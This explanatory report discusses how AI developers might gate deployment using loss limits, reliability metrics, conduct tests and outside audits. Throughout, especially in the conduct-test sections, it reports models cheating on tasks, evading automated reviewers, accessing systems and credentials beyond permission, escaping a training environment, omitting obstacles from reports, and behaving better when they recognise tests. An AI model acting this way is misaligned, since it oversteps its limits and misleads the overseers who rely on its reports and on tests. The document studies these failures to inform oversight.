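A lower loss means better prediction. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's losses as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, a model at 0.99 typically assigns the right token a probability of 37%, and a model at 0.76 assigns it 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability passes 50%.

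Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, learning to predict a very large amount of data. If that is right, loss, which measures prediction error, tracks the source of a model's abilities, whereas a benchmark tests only a few of those abilities. Loss also saturates more slowly than benchmarks do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, grants that loss has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks became obsolete. A developer can measure loss before the training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, so it can give an early warning.

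Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Each limit would therefore be a protective trigger that stops further progress, and the milestone would be a permissive trigger that lets progress resume.

The published data also showed why OpenAI thought this was urgent. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the slower rate and less than five months at the faster one.

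Some of that acceleration may come from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that models that tokenize text differently get different scores, and that OpenAI admits to having little test data. He doubts that this explains the whole curve. He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. This is a serious problem for choosing a limit, because 0.70 might turn out to be comfortably safe or already too late.

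### Altman and Brockman's proposal

On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the industry limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They suggested using perplexity to measure capability and wanted the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

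*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the company's proposal gives no value for the limit, names nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the proposal, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair to the text, since a trigger can't fire without a threshold or a decision-maker. But OpenAI had shown some evidence of good faith. It had published data that help its competitors, and it reported that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

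### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool, but gives three reasons why it would make a poor limit.

His main objection is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists his figures, which compare OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index:

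| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is too large to blame on the choice of test, though a sceptic might want to see the comparison on an outside measure because the index is Anthropic's own.

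Kaplan also argues that developers could game the limit by changing how they train a model or format the test, so that the model's loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Such gaming, known as adversarial Goodhart, would take a developer almost no effort. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) emphasises, so nobody can compare one company's 0.80 with another's.

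The last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. If so, a trigger meant to prevent harm would make it more likely. A model that learns from rewards can learn to get them in ways its developer didn't intend. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

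Kaplan's figures are a very strong objection to a limit based on loss alone, but a much weaker one to Pachocki's proposal, which based limits on loss "and other measurements".

### How much a cap would slow progress

Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue if developers stopped improving perplexity. He fitted a linear regression to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index from its release date and the perplexity of its underlying pretrained model. The release date captures improvements that pretraining doesn't explain.

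At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so:

6.9 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 52%

The 95% confidence interval is 35% to 75%. On the central estimate, two years under a cap would produce about as much progress as one year without it. Ivanov measured perplexity on web text, code and other material and got similar results for each, which makes it less likely that tests on code alone are misleading.

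He describes halving as the most that a cap could achieve, because companies would move staff and computing power into methods the cap doesn't cover. He also isn't sure that the estimate applies to the leading companies' closed models. The estimate still fits Kaplan's objection well and usefully quantifies it. Slowing progress by half could give safety researchers valuable time, but the cap would not be the "stopping point" that Pachocki has called for.

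Thresholds based on training compute have a similar gap. 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. California's SB 53 uses 10^26 operations as its threshold for frontier developers, so a newcomer could build comparable models with similar methods without becoming a frontier developer under the law.

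### What Kaplan would measure instead

Mowshowitz complained on November 30 that Anthropic preferred capability evaluations but had failed to name a concrete alternative to perplexity. Kaplan now proposes tracking three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would combine these measures with Amodei's suggestion that a company wait for some time after finishing a new model before using its frontier-advancing internal models to develop more powerful AI. Kaplan also raises the possibility of embedding evaluators in the companies.

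His second measure bears most directly on stages of autonomy. A model that can evade monitoring lowers the catch rate even if the number of checks stays the same, so a high score is a good reason to keep a person involved or to restrict what the model can reach. A low score is harder to interpret, because a model that is good at hiding its actions may also be able to hide that ability from its testers.

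## Tests of reliability and conduct

Before the invoice company lets its agent pay bills without a clerk, it needs to know how the agent behaves on an ordinary day. A capability evaluation shows whether the agent can spot a forged invoice, but not whether it spots the same forgery every time (reliability) or stays within its instructions when it could do otherwise (conduct). If the bank blocks a payment, for example, the agent should report the problem rather than look for a manager's password and send the money anyway.

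Companies use tests of reliability and conduct mainly as permissive triggers.

Capability and conduct can be hard to measure separately. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of the model's capability therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the cheating.

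### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability into four dimensions, which they take from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They measure these with twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Metrics | How the invoice agent might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on repeated runs; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost and time | It pays an invoice on one run and rejects it on the next |
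| Robustness | Success despite faulty tools; despite changed data formats; despite reworded instructions | It misreads due dates after a supplier changes its date format |
| Predictability | Confidence that matches the success rate (calibration); higher confidence on successes than on failures (discrimination); a combined measure called the Brier score | It is 99% confident in payments that it gets wrong |
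| Safety | Share of tasks in which it breaks no rule; severity of the violations | It sends one supplier's bank details to another |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, changed data formats and gave tools a 20% chance of failing.

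Over 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Models that could solve a task often failed it on another run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled faulty tools well, but many did worse when someone reworded the request.

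Calibration improved noticeably, but on GAIA the newest models were no better than earlier ones at distinguishing their successes from their failures. This is a serious weakness at any stage where people review only the cases the agent is unsure about.

The gap between accuracy and reliability is probably real, though the overall score may exaggerate it. Two of the robustness metrics, which make up two-ninths of that score, had little room to rise because most models were already near the maximum. Rabanser and colleagues also tested only one agent design per benchmark and used only 26 customer service tasks.

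They leave safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, each time with the worst possible consequences. On their scale, its safety score is:

1 − (chance of a violation × average severity) = 1 − (0.01 × 1) = 0.99

Including a safety score of 0.99 would raise the average of an agent that scored 0.80 on everything else. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint. A company that follows them still has to set a strict limit, because 0.99 looks like an excellent score.

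### Outcome consistency

The consistency of outcomes is easy to calculate. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its score for that task is:

Outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

The agent's overall score is the average of its task scores. With five runs per task, a task's score is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if they split four to one either way, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

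Suppose the invoice company tests two agents on the same five invoices, five times each, and both get 20 of the 25 runs right. Agent A handles four invoices correctly every time and always fails on the one in a foreign currency, so it scores 1. Agent B gets each invoice right four times out of five, so it scores 0.36. The company could let agent A pay domestic invoices on its own and send the foreign ones to the clerk. It couldn't divide the work this way with agent B, whose mistakes could fall on any invoice.

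An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1 for consistency, so a permissive trigger needs a separate pass mark for accuracy. With only five runs, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average, even though its true consistency is zero. Rabanser and colleagues corrected this calculation after an early version of their paper, so older figures may not match newer ones.

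### Higher standards for more autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents should be held to a higher standard of reliability as they gain autonomy. Coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because a programmer reviews the code before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest can be a useful assistant but would be an unacceptable replacement for the person who checks its work.

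The expected-harm formula shows how much the standard should rise. Suppose the invoice company accepts one uncaught bad payment per 1,000 payments. If the clerk catches 80% of bad payments, the agent can get one in 200 wrong. Without the clerk, it can get only one in 1,000 wrong, so its error rate has to be one-fifth as high.

If the clerk catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's paid testers did, the agent already needs an error rate below about 0.12% at the approval stage. Removing the clerk then hardly changes the required error rate, because the clerk provided little protection.

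Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they move an agent from a pilot to real work. They warn that developers can game such scores, and that an agent can be consistent and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share. Their tests also leave out deliberate attacks, such as forged invoices.

### Errors over many steps

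Small error rates add up when an agent works through a long task. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the task fails after any mistake, the chance of completing it is p^n. Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, gives the example of an agent that succeeds at 95% of steps and so completes only about 36% of 20-step tasks. Higher success rates per step help a great deal:

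| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Correlated errors can make the success rate much higher than p^n, though Alenezi considers p^n an upper bound in practice because errors often correlate and can cascade. Suppose the invoice agent settles disputes with suppliers in 20 steps, and 5% of disputes involve handwritten documents that it can't read. If it fails every step of those disputes and no step of the others, it succeeds at 95% of steps and settles 95% of disputes, whereas p^n would predict about 36%. A cascade makes a failed dispute more expensive but doesn't lower the success rate, because the dispute had already failed at the first mistake.

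The agent can also complete fewer than 36% of disputes, for instance if the company measured the 95% on short tasks and the agent does worse late in a long one. If its success rate per step drops to 90% for the last ten steps, it will complete only 21% of disputes.

Running each whole task several times would show which of these descriptions fits. If the mistakes are random, the agent will settle any given dispute in about 36% of runs, and its outcome consistency will be about 0.08. If they all come from handwriting, each dispute will turn out the same way every time, and outcome consistency will be 1.

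Agents can also recover from mistakes. If an agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors before they do any damage, its effective success rate per step is:

1 − (1 − p) × (1 − r)

If the agent's success rate per step (p) is 95% and the share of errors repaired (r) is 80%, the success rate with repairs is 99% per step and 82% over 20 steps, more than double the 36% without repairs. But the gain carries over to the next stage only if the agent makes the repairs itself, without the clerk's help.

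METR's 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 needs similar care because it is measured at a success rate of only 50%. If the model made errors at a constant rate, it would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about ten minutes or less.

### OpenAI's conduct tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, describes tests that put an obstacle or a temptation in the model's way. It compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol:

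| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around an automated reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around a warning, such as an "access denied" message | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked off-limits systems during a very hard hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused a harmful or unauthorised outcome in simulated office work | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Received a serious misconduct flag in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

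The office figures are for models that had instructions about when to ask for the user's approval. Without those instructions, Sol's rate was 18.8% and Astra's 3.4%.

In one of the flagged coding tasks, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. A rate of 0.063% is low, but it would mean about 63 such flags in 100,000 tasks.

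OpenAI cautions that a test without failures doesn't show that a model will respect every restriction elsewhere. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra on simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra's 0% failure rate in OpenAI's hacking exercise would therefore have been a poor guide to its conduct in a slightly different one.

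### GPT-6.1 Astra and the September pause

Later that month, OpenAI called off a release because of conduct tests. It confirmed on September 28 that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which measure whether a model acts as its developer intends. Jain said it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to overstep its limits in pursuit of a task.

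Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that observers had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. A capability score alone would have favoured the release, even though the improvement would have encouraged customers to check the model less just as its conduct was getting worse.

The release decision was a permissive trigger for wider use, and OpenAI let it override a launch it had already planned. This is good evidence that conduct tests can prevail over commercial momentum. But OpenAI also chose the tests, set the passing standard and judged the result. Jackson credits the company for its decision but argues that a private company should not make it.

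OpenAI had paused training of its latest models a few days earlier as a protective step, in response to incidents rather than test scores. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer. In one case, agents reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet without being asked. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that OpenAI's incident report links the pause to a separate event on September 20, when an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment.

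This was OpenAI's second pause in three months. The company had also paused in July, after disclosing that its models were involved in a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face. This time it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". That condition is a permissive trigger with no stated measurement or threshold, so outsiders could not tell when OpenAI had met it.

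GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November (OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, November 17, 2026). According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the main changes were that OpenAI increased its monitoring, strengthened its internal security and made the model more cautious about high-risk requests, after finding that users could more easily talk the model out of its safety rules. These measures mostly raise the catch rate or make misuse harder.

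The model did not behave clearly better than GPT-6 Astra. It performed similarly on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. An invoice agent with this habit might report that it had paid every bill, without mentioning that the bank had rejected three.

The card's highlights compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra rather than with the shelved GPT-6.1. They therefore don't show how much the model that passed improved on the one that failed, or whether OpenAI fixed the faults that stopped GPT-6.1's release. Mowshowitz considers even equal scores a bad sign, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

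### Models that recognise tests

Tests become misleading partly because models can increasingly tell when they are being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the records from six groups of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. It seems to have recognised most of the tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

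A model that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily think about it while working. In 27% of runs in tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being evaluated. The safety organisation Apollo Research found such remarks in 41% of GPT-6 Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting and in 51% at the maximum, according to OpenAI. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

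A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. In some runs, the instructions began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line added, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers one artificial task.

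An effect of this size would make a pass mark nearly meaningless. Suppose a model recognises a share s of test cases. It misbehaves in a share a of the cases it recognises and a share b of the others. Its measured rate is then:

s × a + (1 − s) × b

If a model misbehaves in 7% of the cases it recognises as tests and 34% of all other cases, it will pass a test that allows a 10% misbehaviour rate once it recognises more than 89% of the test cases. If it recognised 98.9% of them, its measured rate would be 7.3%, but its rate in real use would be 34%, nearly five times as high. It would still pass if the limit were lowered to 8%.

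A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. AISI found that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated. If it attacked outside targets only because it had correctly concluded that they were fake, the test overstated the danger. For a permissive trigger, this is the less harmful error because it delays a safe agent instead of promoting a dangerous one.

OpenAI suggests that if a model reasons about how it will be graded on a test, the test should be treated much like one whose questions the model saw in training. When the company excluded coding tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than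 earlier models' reasoning revealed about theirs.

A more direct safeguard would be to repeat peralice's comparison for every candidate model. The evaluator would run each test with and without a line telling the model it is being tested, and apply the pass mark to the worse result. A large gap between the results would itself count as a failure, since it shows that the model's good conduct depends on believing it is being tested.

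### Rehearsing the next stage

Using real work can also make tests harder for a model to recognize. Williams and colleagues take past conversations with an older model, remove its last reply and have the new model write one instead. Graders count how often the new model misbehaves, and the researchers use that rate as a forecast, which they compare with the model's behavior after release. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

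The forecasts were useful but uneven. For types of prohibited content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Across all 20 types of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, however, the method was no more accurate than assuming that the new model would behave like its predecessor. Its worst forecast was for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which it predicted would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from technical differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers may be able to remove.

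Like a small canary, a simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a disaster that happens once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues also caution that their results don't show how well the method works when there is a sudden change in what a model can do in its surroundings. Promotion to a new stage is often such a change. If all the past conversations come from a stage where a clerk approved every payment, they contain few situations in which the agent could have sent money by itself.

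Tests of reliability and conduct come closer than the other candidate triggers to measuring the failure rate at the next stage. An evaluator can test the agent without its human supervisor before the company removes that supervisor from the real work, whereas revenue, user counts and a clean supervised record all describe the agent's current stage. A passing score is more informative the more closely the test resembles the real work, including its temptations and the people who try to cheat.

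The invoice company could connect a copy of its payment system to a fake bank and run the agent there with its future permissions and no clerk. It would run each of last year's invoices several times and add new forgeries made by someone trying to fool the agent. It would also make some payments fail for no obvious reason, to see what the agent does next. The permissive trigger would have separate pass marks for errors, consistency and broken rules, so that a good score on one could not make up for a bad score on another. The company would also record the error rate it expects after promotion. If audits of real payments then found an error rate several times higher, a protective trigger would bring back the clerk's approval.

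## Audit outcomes

A vendor that tests its own agent also designs the tests, interprets the results and earns more if the agent passes. An audit gives part of that work to someone who did not build the system. The invoice company could use an audit as a permissive trigger, requiring a pass before it drops the clerk's approvals, or as a protective trigger, restoring the approvals after a bad finding. Most outside examinations of AI companies have been neither kind of trigger, because the company is free to continue regardless of what the auditor finds.

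### What auditors examine

A procedural audit checks whether a developer followed its own policy. Anthropic plans to commission one about once a year, covering "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The auditor could confirm that the right executives approved a risk report on time even if the report was wrong.

An audit of evidence checks whether the safety case holds. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on its survey of 16 researchers, which METR considered weak evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

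An audit checks whether the system behaves as the developer says. The auditor might run the invoice agent on new forgeries, or try to get a bad payment past the company's checks. METR has done the second kind of test at Anthropic and OpenAI by attacking the systems that monitor their internal agents.

Only audits of evidence and of the system can show directly whether the failure rate and catch rate would be acceptable at the next stage. An audit of procedures can't show this directly, because a company can follow a bad policy perfectly. But some procedures do affect the catch rate. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that risk depends on factors such as whether a company's monitors cover every deployment. An auditor learns more about safety by checking this than by checking that a committee met on schedule.

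Apollo also argues that testing only the finished model is too late. In its view, such tests could not have caught the problems behind the cyberattack on Hugging Face, because the problems arose much earlier in development. To catch such problems, an auditor has to work inside the company while it trains and uses the model.

### How much a pass proves

Suppose 20% of the agents on the market are unsafe, meaning that they would make more bad payments without a clerk than the invoice company can accept. An audit detects 70% of the unsafe agents and passes 95% of the safe ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an agent is unsafe even though it passed:

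P(unsafe | pass) = (0.20 × 0.30) ÷ (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.06 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 7%

Out of 1,000 agents, the audit would pass 60 of the 200 unsafe ones and 760 of the 800 safe ones. It would fail the other 180, of which 140 (78%) are unsafe. Failing the audit is therefore a good reason to bring back the clerk. A pass cuts the risk that an agent is unsafe by almost two-thirds, but about one in 14 promoted agents would still be unsafe.

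The result also depends on the starting figure. If half the agents on the market were unsafe, 24% of those that passed would be.

A pass means much less if the developer chooses what the auditor sees. Suppose the audit consists of five test runs, and the agent fails if any run goes wrong. An unsafe agent that gets 21% of its runs wrong would pass about 30% of the time, which matches the 70% detection rate above. Now suppose the developer performs ten runs and submits the best five. The auditor sees a failure only if at least six of the ten runs went wrong, which happens about 1% of the time.

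| What the auditor sees | Share of unsafe agents detected | Share of passed agents that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| All the relevant evidence | 70% | 7% |
| No evidence of the fault in half of the unsafe agents | 35% | 15% |
| The best five of ten runs | 1% | 20% |

In the last case, the invoice company learns almost nothing from the audit. A second auditor would not help if the vendor submitted the same five runs. If the second audit were independent and as good as the original, only about 2% of the agents that passed both would be unsafe.

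A developer can cause this problem without meaning to deceive anyone, by sharing what its staff consider relevant. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts of its report and other material. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

A year later, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it requested no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A review on these terms can find flaws in the company's reasoning but not faults that the company left out of the report.

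### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help attackers or is commercially sensitive, but evaluators can study that information and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies equipment and office space and can require redactions of some sensitive findings. It can't veto METR's reports, as Boero emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

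METR had already begun its November assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

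METR's central estimate of the speed-up was 2 times, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure had been 1.3 or 3. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The concern is legitimate, since publishing a better training method could accelerate the race, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

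METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

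A gap of 0.03 would normally be trivial, but it mattered here because Anthropic's threshold for AI research was also a factor of two. Anthropic's central estimate was below two, and the public wording implied that the company had not reached its protective trigger, but the private figures left open whether it had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

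These findings informed the public but did not stop anything, because METR has no authority over Anthropic's releases or training. Anthropic announced five days later that it had met the threshold, and the findings may have made that announcement harder to postpone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to obtain the full report, which would show the redacted evidence to people who could make the company act on it.

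### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company. The four organizations publish their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

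The agreements differ in scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement for six people to spend four months studying whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them or their successors. They will examine training, evaluations and internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal such an attempt. This is partly an audit of the system at a stage when outsiders rarely see it.

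Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend). Transluce's staff can read models' unedited reasoning, past test records and safety case documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers can judge how selective OpenAI was with the evidence.

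Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, given how much harm an internal model could do. But the full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can delay a release. The terms don't specify what finding would require the committee to do so.

Critics thought OpenAI had promised more. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not pre-approved. These conversations matter because employees can tell an auditor what to ask for.

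OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits OpenAI for voluntarily choosing capable partners but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce also says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

### When outside review is compulsory

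The April version of Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a risk report covers a model that crosses the AI research threshold and the public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully assess the conclusions. Anthropic's November announcement makes a compulsory review of its next reports much more likely under that wording. Anthropic can also request a review voluntarily, as it did in August. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could also have requested a review of the August report but had not.

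Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment publicly. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report and made their decisions about the models. The review might lead them to change a decision, but it can't serve as a permissive trigger for one they have already made. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board considers the report, and may later require this.

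According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A company can't end these audits by cancelling an agreement, as it could with an embedded evaluator.

A yearly audit fits poorly with the speed of AI releases. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and was on version 5.2 by November. Auditors would often examine a model after customers had started using it, or after a newer model had replaced it. A bad finding would probably inform regulators and the public rather than hold back a release, unless the state used it as grounds for further action.

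### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that shows how much an auditor's incentives can matter. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often falsely reported that a factory was within the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

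The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered most. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than an AI company's safety. But the experiment's design suggests what an independent AI audit would need: an auditor the developer didn't choose, pay that doesn't depend on pleasing the developer, and occasional checks on the auditor's work.

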